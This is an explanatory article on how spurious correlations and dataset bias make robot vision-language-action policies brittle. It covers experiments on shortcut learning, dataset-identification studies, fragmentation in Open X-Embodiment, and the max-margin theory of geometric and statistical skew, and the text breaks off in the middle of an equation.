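# Spurious correlations and dataset bias as causes of brittle robot vision

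## What it means for a robot's vision to rely on the wrong cue

Robot vision is brittle when a robot works well in surroundings like those it was trained in but fails after changes that should not matter, such as a new tablecloth or a moved camera. One cause is the training data. Most robots that use camera images learn from examples. People record pictures or movements, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the recordings. If every recording of a task shares a background, a camera position or a neighbouring object, the network can learn to depend on that detail instead of the object that matters.

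For *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a small dataset with a misleading cue. They recorded a robot arm placing either a tissue bag or a snack bag on a plate, with both bags always on the table. All 20 demonstrations with the tissue bag were filmed by a camera on the left, and all 20 with the snack bag by a camera on the right. They fine-tuned π0, a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence, on these 40 recordings, then tested it with the cameras swapped. When told to place the snack bag while using the left camera, the arm often went for the tissue bag. In swapped tests of this kind, it followed the instruction only a fifth of the time.

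The arm's movement ought to depend on which bag the instruction names and where that bag lies. These are task-relevant factors, properties of the scene or instruction that determine the right action. The camera's position is an incidental factor. It changes how the table looks, so the network has to account for it when interpreting the image, but it doesn't change where the bag is. In the recordings, the left camera always goes with the tissue bag. Such a link between an incidental factor and the right action is a spurious correlation if it need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a learned rule that uses a spurious correlation and works only while the correlation lasts, such as "if the image is from the left camera, choose the tissue bag". Context is everything in an image apart from the object to recognise or handle. A distractor is an object that plays no part in the task, as the tissue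 bag is when the instruction names the snack bag.

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues used it to group problems that researchers had studied under separate names. They illustrated it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when position was no longer correlated with shape.

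The new images with the old arrangement were an in-distribution test, meaning their conditions matched the training data. The rearranged images were an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, and the change in conditions is called a distribution shift. All three rules pass any in-distribution test, so such a test cannot tell them apart. Robot benchmarks have the same weakness. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews models that have near-perfect benchmark scores but fail after small changes to the scene.

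Dataset bias is a broader idea, a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world it should represent. The two-camera recordings are biased because a user could ask for either bag through either camera, and they cover only two of those four combinations. Bias can also occur without a spurious correlation. If someone records every task through a single camera, the dataset is biased, but a model can't use the camera as a shortcut because it is the same for every task. A correlation can also provide a shortcut when it accurately reflects the world. Grazing cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that many opportunities for shortcuts come from natural relationships like this one. A classifier that relies on the grass works for most of these cows but fails on a photo of a cow on a beach.

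### The formal statement

Let u stand for the task-relevant factors, v for the incidental ones and y for the right action. The network sees neither u nor v directly. It receives an observation x, the image and instruction that u and v together produce. Xing and colleagues describe the task by saying that v adds nothing once u is known:

P(y | u, v) = P(y | u)

Write p for probabilities in the training data. The trouble begins when u and v are dependent there:

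p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v)

Since u determines y, and v now carries information about u, v will usually carry information about y too. In the two-camera data, the two recorded combinations of bag and camera each have probability 1/2, and the other two have probability 0. If bag and camera were independent, all four would have probability 1/4. With the left camera, the task is always the tissue bag, so the camera predicts the action as reliably as the instruction does. A model has learned a shortcut if its output changes with v when u is fixed.

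A spurious correlation need not be perfect. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines it for labelled images so that the same incidental attribute appears under more than one label. Such a training set includes some counterexamples, like a horse on grass among the cows. The two-camera data contain none, so a robot could match all 40 recordings equally well by following the instruction or the camera.

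### How classifiers and policies learn

An image classifier scores each label on a fixed list for a given picture, and it learns to do so from pictures that people have labelled. A loss function measures how wrong or hesitant each answer is, and training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the pictures. Ye and colleagues observe that this objective does not account for the incidental attribute. If the attribute correlates with the label and is easier to learn than the intended cue, training tends to use it. A few counterexamples have little effect on an average over thousands of pictures.

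A policy is a model that maps what a robot senses, and often an instruction, to its next movements. In imitation learning, engineers train it to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. The standard method is behavioural cloning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which engineers split each demonstration into pairs of an observation o and the action a that followed, then choose the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all pairs. The policy is trained in the same way as a classifier, but to predict movements instead of labels, so it can learn shortcuts in the same way.

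π0 belongs to a family called vision-language-action (VLA) models. According to Kadam and Parsa, such a model starts from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and further training turns its outputs into robot actions. The name dates from Google DeepMind's RT-2. At each step a typical VLA model for handling objects takes in camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and it puts out a "chunk" of several upcoming actions. Most recent ones have three to seven billion parameters.

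Developers usually pretrain a VLA model on recordings from many robots and then fine-tune it on the robot and tasks at hand. The pretraining data often come from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded movements from 21 institutions. The part of such a pool that comes from one laboratory or one session is called a sub-dataset. A pool is fragmented when its sub-datasets are each narrow and overlap little. The two-camera data are a small, extreme example of this fragmentation.

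A VLA model is supposed to use the instruction to determine which task to perform. When it learns a shortcut, it often relies on something in the image instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) calls these cues visual shortcuts and traces them to small differences in camera position, background or set-up between the recordings of different tasks.

Training may barely penalise a policy for ignoring the instruction, and *APT* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the image almost determines the instruction, so that the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image (its conditional entropy) is at most ε. The instruction then adds at most ε of information to what the image provides, so it can reduce the uncertainty about the action by at most ε. The best policy without access to the instruction therefore has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy with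 access, and in the two-camera case ε is zero.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained with the instruction hidden completed the task in 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with the instruction. The test scenes closely resembled the training scenes, so the model could do nearly as well from the picture alone.

### A correlation that breaks and a condition never seen

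*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides distribution shift into two kinds. Here, p denotes probabilities during training, and q denotes probabilities during testing or use.

In a correlation shift, an incidental condition v occurs both in training (p) and in use (q), but its link to the answer y changes, so p(y | v) ≠ q(y | v). In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, colour correlates with the label in training and the correlation reverses in the test. In a diversity shift, v occurs only in training or only in use, so p(v) · q(v) = 0. PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, shows a diversity shift when the test style is absent from training.

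Each kind has a measure that runs from 0 to 1. With sums in place of the original integrals, the measures are:

- correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(v) q(v)) · Σ |p(y | v) − q(y | v)|, where the outer sum runs over conditions v that occur on both sides and the inner sum over answers y
- diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, where the sum runs over conditions v that occur on one side only

In the robot arm example, suppose both cameras are equally common in training and in the test, but the test swaps their tasks. For each camera, the probabilities of the tissue-bag and snack-bag tasks each change by 1, so the inner sum is 2. The square root term is √(½ · ½) = ½. Correlation shift is therefore ½ · (½ · 2 + ½ · 2) = 1, its maximum, and diversity shift is 0. If the test instead uses only a ceiling camera that no training recording used, diversity shift is ½ · (½ + ½ + 1) = 1 and correlation shift is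 0.

Either change could lower the success rate, but the errors should look different. In the swapped test, an experimenter can use the shortcut "left camera, so tissue bag" to predict which bag the arm will wrongly reach for. The shortcut doesn't cover a ceiling camera, so the experimenter can predict only worse performance there, perhaps a poor grasp or a wavering approach. To show that a robot relied on a spurious cue, an experimenter therefore needs to record what it did wrong as well as how often it failed.

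*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this logic to a coffee-making task whose instructions identify objects by colour (red or blue) or by place (top or bottom). In training, the word "red" was paired with a downward motion. When the experimenters put the red object at the top, the policy still moved down. In another test that recombined these cues, it took the top object regardless of which object the instruction named. Random clumsiness would not produce errors that follow the training pairings.

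The inference has limits. A policy has to output some movement even for an unfamiliar view, and if the ceiling view happens to resemble the left camera's, the arm may go for the tissue bag there too. A broken correlation can also produce ambiguous behavior. Xing and colleagues had people watch each trial and score it for "shortcut degree", a measure of how often a policy performs the task its incidental cue suggests instead of the one requested. Scorers gave half a mark when the arm hesitated or headed between the two objects, and the two-camera model averaged 0.6 out of 1.

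Real conditions also often mix the two kinds of shift, as *DecAug* (2020) noted when it drew the same distinction some months before *OoD-Bench*. The mixture can be hard to see. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of test pictures for ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Its pictures look much like the originals, yet Ye and colleagues estimated an appreciable correlation shift between the two sets. They also found that most of the specialised training methods they compared beat ordinary training on at most one kind of shift, so someone who misidentifies the shift may choose a method that doesn't help.

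### Why a policy's errors compound

A robot policy's mistakes can compound, unlike an image classifier's, because the policy's actions change what its camera sees next. One bad movement can take the robot to a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on this effect. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average when it acts for T steps itself. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't affect later steps.

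Current practice makes this worst case less severe. Lazzati and colleagues compared policies that choose one action at a time with policies that execute chunks of actions. On 90 simulated tasks, chunking raised the average success rate from 68.9% to 89.2%. They attribute part of the gain to reduced compounding, because a chunk relies on a slightly older observation, from before the latest errors had built up. But chunking does not make robots correct their own errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors in twelve manipulation tasks. The error clearly shrank in few states, and it commonly grew in those where the measurement was conclusive. Letting the policy replan after the error rarely made a growing error shrink.

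Compounding errors can therefore make a robot fail without any spurious cue, and they can also hide the signs of one. An arm that reaches for the wrong bag because of the camera may end up in a position that was absent from its training data and knock over the plate. The final failure then looks like clumsiness, even though it began with a broken correlation. The first movements of a trial are probably better evidence of a spurious cue. The shortcut score partly accounts for this by giving zero to any trial in which the arm tried to follow the instruction, even if it then dropped the bag.

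## How spurious correlations get into image and robot datasets

Xing and colleagues introduced the link between camera and bag deliberately, but most spurious correlations get into datasets unintentionally, through people's decisions about what to photograph, how to photograph it and what to leave out. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) named the main ways this happens in photograph collections, and most of them apply to robot recordings too.

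### Selection, capture and negative examples

A dataset has selection bias when it over-represents certain kinds of picture. A dataset built from keyword searches, for example, contains only the kinds of picture that those searches return. Robot datasets are especially prone to this because a laboratory can only record the tasks it has equipment for, in the rooms it has. If its only sink is in a toy kitchen, every washing-up task it records will show a toy kitchen in the background.

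Capture bias comes from habits in taking pictures. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, and Torralba and Efros noticed that almost all the mugs in a Google image search for "mug" had the handle on the right. A robot dataset acquires the same bias if the camera stays on one stand for months, or if the operator always sets the mug down with its handle towards the gripper to make the demonstration easier.

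An object classifier also needs pictures without the object, and negative set bias arises when these don't cover enough of the rest of the world. Nearly every photo of a boat has water in it, so a classifier can learn to detect water instead of boats unless its negative examples include plenty of rivers, lakes and seas with no boat. To measure this, Torralba and Efros trained car and person detectors on each of six datasets, then replaced the negatives in each test with a mixture from all six. For three of the datasets, performance fell by 15 to 22%. Detectors trained on ImageNet did no worse, which Torralba and Efros attributed to its more varied negatives.

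Robot demonstrations usually show only what to do, so they have no negative examples in this sense. The closest equivalent is an object on the table that the robot should leave alone. Xing and colleagues left such objects out of a second set of recordings, in which the arm moved a banana or a watermelon with the other fruit absent. A policy trained on these recordings never had to distinguish between the fruits, so it could ignore which one the instruction named. When both fruits were on the table, the policy mostly did ignore the instruction's choice of fruit. Each fruit also had its own camera and background in the recordings, so the missing second fruit was probably only part of the reason.

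Torralba and Efros also mention label bias, which arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "lawn" and "grass". Robot instructions could have a similar problem. If one laboratory writes "put" and another writes "place", the verb identifies the laboratory that made the recording.

Such biases offer a shortcut only if they vary with the task. Xing and colleagues found this pattern in Berkeley AutoLab UR5 and CMU Stretch, two sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moved around in the background during recording, and the background happened to change when the task did. The CMU Stretch recordings come from several separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In a third sub-dataset, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it offered no shortcut.

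More data won't necessarily help. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) points out that dataset builders typically choose a list of classes and fill each one with whatever images they can find, which statisticians call quota sampling. The error of a random sample shrinks as the sample grows, but the error of a quota sample may not, because it comes from how people picked the images. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that dataset bias is unsolvable, which may be true if the goal is to represent every image a camera could take, as they want a test set to do. Preventing a particular shortcut is much easier. To stop a policy from using the camera position, a laboratory only has to make that position independent of the task, even if the dataset is unrepresentative in every other way.

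### Guessing which dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros also devised a test for dataset bias called "Name That Dataset". If datasets were all fair samples of the same visual world, it should be hard to tell which one a picture came from. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, to name the source. On new images it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of this was expected because some datasets focused on whole scenes and others on single objects, so they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. The car pictures differed between datasets. For example, Caltech-101 strongly favoured side views, while ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

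Classifiers also performed worse outside their own dataset. Car classifiers had an average precision of 53.4% on their own dataset and 27.5% on the others. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The gap reflects differences in difficulty between datasets as well as bias. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet itself, mostly because two of the others were easy.

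Over the following decade, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on three of them: YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from a web crawl). They trained a modern neural network on a million images from each dataset to identify which one an image came from, then tested it on 10,000 others from each. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then tried all 20 trios from a group of six datasets. Accuracy was above 62% for every trio and above 80% for 16 of them. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the original trio, even though they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

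As a control, Liu and He also trained a network to tell apart three "pseudo-datasets" drawn at random from YFCC, which had no systematic differences. The network could memorise the training images if there weren't too many, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, no better than chance. The 84.7% accuracy therefore reflects real differences between the original datasets.

To find out what those differences were, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, transformed every image to keep only certain information, trained a new network on the results, and measured how often it could still identify the source dataset. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so accuracy on the original images was slightly lower, at 82.0%.

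| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only (high spatial frequencies) | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only (low spatial frequencies) | 70.4% |
| Object category of each pixel | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
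| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Almost any kind of information in an image helps identify the dataset it came from. Even the average colour helps, because YFCC's images are darker than those in the other datasets. The percentages don't show how much each kind contributes to the 82.0%, because the kinds overlap. For instance, an outline often shows what the object is.

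Zeng and colleagues trace several of the differences to how people collected the images. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, probably because Flickr users like to upload them. DataComp has more products on plain backgrounds and fewer kinds of object per image. Its builders kept web images that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object, so DataComp may have inherited ImageNet's selection bias.

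Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that such differences in content explain the high accuracies. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. In their experiments, these traces alone were enough for networks to classify computer-generated images with no meaningful content. They also question whether the task requires understanding content, since a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's tests, far above the human volunteers.

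Another proposed test is to describe each image using DINOv2, a network whose training makes it much less sensitive to resolution, and sort the descriptions into as many clusters as there are datasets, without using the dataset labels. The resulting clusters matched the datasets little better than chance.

Both sides are probably partly right. Resizing traces would help explain why fine detail alone gave 79.2% accuracy. But captions alone gave 63.8%, and a caption has no resolution. Clustering can also miss real differences in content, because it groups images by whatever varies most, such as whether they show a dog or a car, and every large dataset has both. If 60% of one dataset's images and 30% of another's were taken outdoors, the clusters might hardly reflect the difference, while a classifier trained on the dataset labels would use it.

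High accuracy therefore proves only that the datasets differ in some way that a network can detect. The difference may not be in the content, and a network trained for some other purpose may not rely on it. Each dataset may even represent what it is supposed to cover fairly, since fair samples of street scenes from Norway and Kenya would be easy to tell apart. Low accuracy doesn't rule out bias either. Nobody can distinguish the three pseudo-datasets, yet all of them have Flickr's surplus of outdoor scenes.

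A spurious correlation arises only if the source of an image also predicts the right answer. This link is often weak in web collections, where knowing that a photo came from Flickr is little help in predicting whether it shows a cat. In a pool of robot recordings, however, the source can be a strong predictor of the task. The dispute over resizing traces also matters less for robots, because a policy could identify a laboratory by a camera's characteristic blur just as well as by the tablecloth.

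### How Open X-Embodiment compares with web data

Xing and colleagues analysed 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that developers have used to train several robot policies. These contain 182,158 different tasks, counted by instruction, but only 165 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, so a policy that recognises one of these from the image has narrowed the possible tasks to fewer than ten.

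To measure how varied the images were, they took the first camera image of each recording, since the later ones usually look much the same. They converted it into a list of numbers, or feature vector, by joining the outputs of DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They then scaled the vectors to a common length, so that the distance between two vectors indicates how different the images are. The diversity of a sub-dataset D is

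S_diversity(D) = 1 / E[exp(−t‖a − b‖²)]

Here a and b are the vectors of two images drawn at random from D, E is the average over such draws, and t determines how close two vectors must be to count as similar. Two identical images contribute 1 to the average, and two very different ones contribute almost nothing. The diversity score is roughly a count of distinct scenes. Suppose a sub-dataset has k equally common scenes, with nearly identical images within each scene and very different images across scenes. Two random images then show the same scene 1/k of the time, so the diversity is about k.

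The disparity of a pool of m sub-datasets uses the same measure of similarity, but with a and b drawn from two different sub-datasets, Dᵢ and Dⱼ:

S_disparity = m(m − 1) / Σ E[exp(−t‖a − b‖²)], where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

It is high when images from different sub-datasets rarely resemble each other.

Xing and colleagues calculated the same scores for ten collections of web photographs and captioned images, including ImageNet, COCO and LAION-400M. With t set to 20, all the robot sub-datasets were much less diverse than these collections. Even DROID, whose creators set out to record more varied scenes, scored several orders of magnitude lower. But the exponential exaggerates such gaps. If every pair of images has a squared distance of 0.1, the diversity is e² ≈ 7, while at 0.5 it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. A fivefold difference in squared distance becomes a 3,000-fold difference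 in the score, so the ranking of the datasets is more informative than the size of the gap.

The disparity results depend on t. When t is low, a loose resemblance counts as a match, and the robot sub-datasets look more alike than the web collections do because nearly all of them show a robot at a table indoors. At high t, where only close matches count, the robot sub-datasets overlap much less than the web collections do, because images from one laboratory almost never closely match those from another. Xing and colleagues divide disparity by diversity to get a single measure of fragmentation.

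These scores don't separate task-relevant factors from incidental ones, since an image's feature vector reflects both the objects and the wall behind them. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure the variety of object positions or grasps, and that they didn't identify which correlations policies trained on the full pool use. The measurements do show that the pool is fragmented, which gives policies plenty of opportunity to learn shortcuts.

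### Why fragmentation creates correlations

Xing and colleagues use two propositions about a pool of two equally large sub-datasets to connect fragmentation to spurious correlation. As before, u is task-relevant and v is incidental. For example, u can be the object's position and v the camera's viewpoint. Xing and colleagues assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, so any link between them must come from the pooling.

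The entropy H(u) is the uncertainty about u in bits. If u has k equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ k. The mutual information I(u, v) is the number of bits by which knowing one factor reduces the uncertainty about the other. Xing and colleagues normalise it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The first proposition covers sub-datasets with no overlap, meaning that no position and no viewpoint occurs in both. In that case,

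Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) is the sum of the entropies within the sub-datasets. The proof is short. The viewpoint reveals which of the two sub-datasets an image belongs to, which is one bit of information. It reveals nothing more about the position, because the two are independent within each sub-dataset, so I(u, v) = 1. The uncertainty about the position is one bit for the choice of sub-dataset plus the average uncertainty within them, so H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂))/2. The same holds for v. Substituting these into the definition gives 2/(2 + C/2), which equals 4/(C + 4).

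If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the normalised mutual information is 1. If each has four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely positions, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the normalised mutual information is 4/12, or 1/3. Xing and colleagues conclude from this that diversity within sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation.

But the mutual information is one bit in both cases. The normalised value falls only because the entropies in the denominator are larger. In the second case, the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty and rules out four of the eight positions.

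What does change is the uncertainty about the position that remains once the viewpoint is known, H(u | v):

| Positions per sub-dataset | Viewpoints per sub-dataset | I(u, v) | Ī(u, v) | H(u \| v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 1 bit | 1/3 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 bits |

This remaining uncertainty seems a better basis for the argument. It resembles the ε in the proof from *APT*, which limits how much a policy loses in training by ignoring the instruction. When the uncertainty is 0, a policy can match every recording using the viewpoint alone. At 2 bits, the policy has to locate the object, so training favors the right cue. But it could still use the viewpoint to rule out half the positions, and would then fail if the object appeared in one of them.

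The last two rows show why the normalised value can mislead. It is 1/2 in both, but adding positions forces the policy to look at the object and adding viewpoints doesn't. With one position and four viewpoints per sub-dataset, the viewpoint still determines the position completely. Yet in simulation, Xing and colleagues found that a wider range of viewpoints reduced reliance on the shortcut. The proposition doesn't really explain this. One possible reason is that a rule covering many viewpoints is harder to learn. Another is that the test viewpoints stayed fixed while the training range widened, so the training views may have come closer to the test views.

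More diversity can strengthen spurious correlations when the factors are not independent within each sub-dataset, as in CMU Stretch. Suppose a pool has ten equally common tasks, five in each of two sub-datasets, and each sub-dataset has one viewpoint. The viewpoint then carries one bit of information about the task. If every task has its own viewpoint instead, the pool has ten viewpoints, but the viewpoint now identifies the task exactly and carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. When Xing and colleagues trained a small VLA model on data like this, its success rate on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

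### What overlap does

The second proposition allows the sub-datasets to share some positions and viewpoints. It gives an upper limit:

Ī(u, v) ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K measures the overlap between the two sub-datasets. It is the sum of the probabilities, in each sub-dataset, of every position and viewpoint that occurs in both. K is 0 if they share nothing and 4 if they share everything. In the example with four positions and four viewpoints per sub-dataset, C is 8, so the limit is 1/3 without overlap. If the sub-datasets share two positions and two viewpoints, K is 2 and the limit falls to 1/5. If they share all of them, the limit is 0.

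Overlap helps because a viewpoint found in both sub-datasets no longer identifies which one an image came from. This argument is stronger than the one about diversity because overlap reduces the mutual information itself, from one bit to a quarter of a bit when the sub-datasets share half of their positions and viewpoints.

However, the proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera, and both record tasks with a tissue bag and a snack bag. The first uses the left camera in 90% of its recordings and the tissue bag in 90%, choosing them independently. The second uses each in 10%, also independently. The laboratories share all four values, so K is 4 and the limit should be 0. But in the pooled data, 82% of the recordings from the left camera involve the tissue bag, and the normalised mutual information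 is about 0.32. Even when laboratories use the same cameras and objects, at least one of the two must also occur in the same proportions in both laboratories to remove the correlation.

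## Why training uses the background when the object is also visible

A network trained on biased data often learns to use the background even though the object is usually visible too. One explanation is that if the object is sometimes hard to make out, the background adds information, and using it lowers the training error. Another explanation applies even when the object alone would always give the right answer. Many different rules then fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure tends to arrive at one that uses the background.

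### When the object is hard to make out

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 90% of pictures, because some animals are far away or half hidden. The background, grass or sand, indicates the right label in 95%. Given the label, the two cues err independently. The best way to combine such cues is to give each a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is how often it is right, and then side with the label that has more weight behind it:

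- shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
- background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

The background and the object's shape indicate the same class in 86% of pictures, and the classifier is right in 99.4% of those. In the other 14%, the background outweighs the shape, and the classifier is right 68% of the time. The classifier's answer therefore always matches the background, and the shape affects only its confidence.

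| Rule | Background as in training | Background unrelated to the label | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, best weights | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A network that ignored the background would make twice as many errors on the training data, so training favours networks that use the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind between a model's reliance on a spurious cue and its error on in-distribution tests.

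If the background were right only 80% of the time, its weight would be 1.39, and the model would follow the shape whenever the two disagreed. Using the background would still lower the training loss, because the loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its answer. When cues vary by degree, even a weak background cue can change the answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider two cues that each equal the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise. The best weight for each cue is then inversely proportional to the variance of its noise (the paper prints the standard deviation, apparently by mistake). As the noise in the object cue approaches zero, so does the background's share of the weight.

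The statistical explanation therefore applies only while the object cue is noisy. It may often be noisy for a robot, because the gripper can hide the object as the arm reaches for it.

### When the object is always enough

Networks also use the background when the object determines the label completely. To find out why, Nagarajan and colleagues defined a class of tasks that ought to be easy, with five conditions that each exclude a more obvious cause of failure:

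- The object cue always determines the label.
- Object cues are distributed in the same way in training and in the test.
- Among pictures with the same label, the background is unrelated to the object's exact appearance.
- The background takes only two values in training.
- The object and the background occupy separate parts of the input, so the model doesn't have to disentangle them.

In the simplest such task, the object cue is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the background cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand, with a few exceptions, so the dataset contains four kinds of point. A linear classifier multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive.

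Many choices of weights classify all four kinds correctly. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches this classifier if a linear classifier trains for long enough on data that a linear rule can separate.

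In the four-point task, the maximum-margin classifier gives the background no weight, however rare the exceptions are. Any weight on the background would lower the score of a cow on sand, and the object weight would have to grow to compensate. Yet classifiers trained on real pictures do use the background, so the four-point task must leave something out. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two missing factors, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

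### Geometric skew

Some objects are harder to recognise than others. A large group of pictures will include some hard cases, but a small group may not. If there are only a few exceptions, they may all be clear pictures, and this changes which classifier has the widest margin.

For example, suppose the hardest cow on grass has an object cue of only 1, while the few cows on sand all have an object cue of 5. Let the background cue be +2 for grass and −2 for sand, and let camels mirror the cows. A classifier that uses only the object needs a weight of 1 to give the hardest cow a score of 1. But a classifier with a weight of ⅓ on each cue also works:

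- hard cow on grass: (1 + 2)/3 = 1
- clear cow on sand: (5 − 2)/3 = 1

The classifier's weight vector has a length of 0.47 instead of 1, so its margin is about twice as wide, and these are the maximum-margin weights. It classifies all the training data correctly. If it is later given a hard cow on sand, the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −⅓ and it outputs "camel".

The general result uses the ratio r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. Here ‖w_min‖ is the length of the smallest weight vector that gives every exception a score of at least 1 using the object alone, and ‖w_all‖ is the same for the whole dataset. Let s be the background's contribution to the score, its weight times its size. Leaving out some small terms, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

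1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, s is at least 0.6, so swapping the background changes a score by at least 1.2. That is enough to misclassify the training pictures nearest the boundary. If r is 0.9, s is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose for values of r in between. In the cow example, r is 0.2 and s is 0.67, while the lower bound on s is 0.11 and the upper bound is 4.

The argument depends on r being small when exceptions are rare. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on MNIST's handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that separating more pictures required longer weight vectors. They suspect this happens because larger samples include more of the rare, hard examples, but they don't prove that it must.

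To isolate geometric skew, they fitted maximum-margin classifiers, which don't depend on the length of training. One task was to predict from a table of personal data whether someone had a high or low level of obesity. In the original data, public transport use was almost unrelated to obesity level, and the classifier got every test case right. They then selected a biased training set in which the transport feature matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. The classifier trained on this set scored 99.5% on test cases where the feature matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't, although the other features were still enough to classify everyone correctly.

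Geometric skew can also cause failures when the visible incidental factor is not correlated with the label. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photos of cats and dogs blue or green, independently of the animal. About 20 of the 18,000 training photos were green. When all the test photos were green, a standard image network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

The proposed explanation is that the network could use the difference between the blue and green channels. In a blue picture, this difference is a fainter copy of the photograph, so it helps to identify the animal. In a green picture, it is a negative of the photograph, which can lead the network to the wrong animal. The difference therefore predicts the label until the tint changes, even though the tint itself doesn't predict the label. Similarly, if one kind of lighting is very rare in a robot's recordings,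 its policy could depend on the lighting even when the developer has made the lighting independent of the task.

### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier slowly, and real training stops long before it gets there. On the four-point data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent kept some weight on the background, even though the maximum-margin classifier puts none there.

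The model learns to use the background because, in the first steps of training, the background weight grows almost as fast as the object weight. At the start, all pictures have about the same loss, so they affect the weights about equally. If the background matches the label in a share p of pictures, each step changes the background weight in proportion to p − (1 − p), or 0.9 when p is 0.95. The object matches the label in every picture, so its weight changes in proportion to 1. Later, the pictures whose background doesn't match the label have higher losses than the others and reduce the background weight, but by then all the losses are small and the weights change very little.

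For an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, the equations have an exact solution. After training time t (the number of steps times their size), starting from zero,

background weight = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

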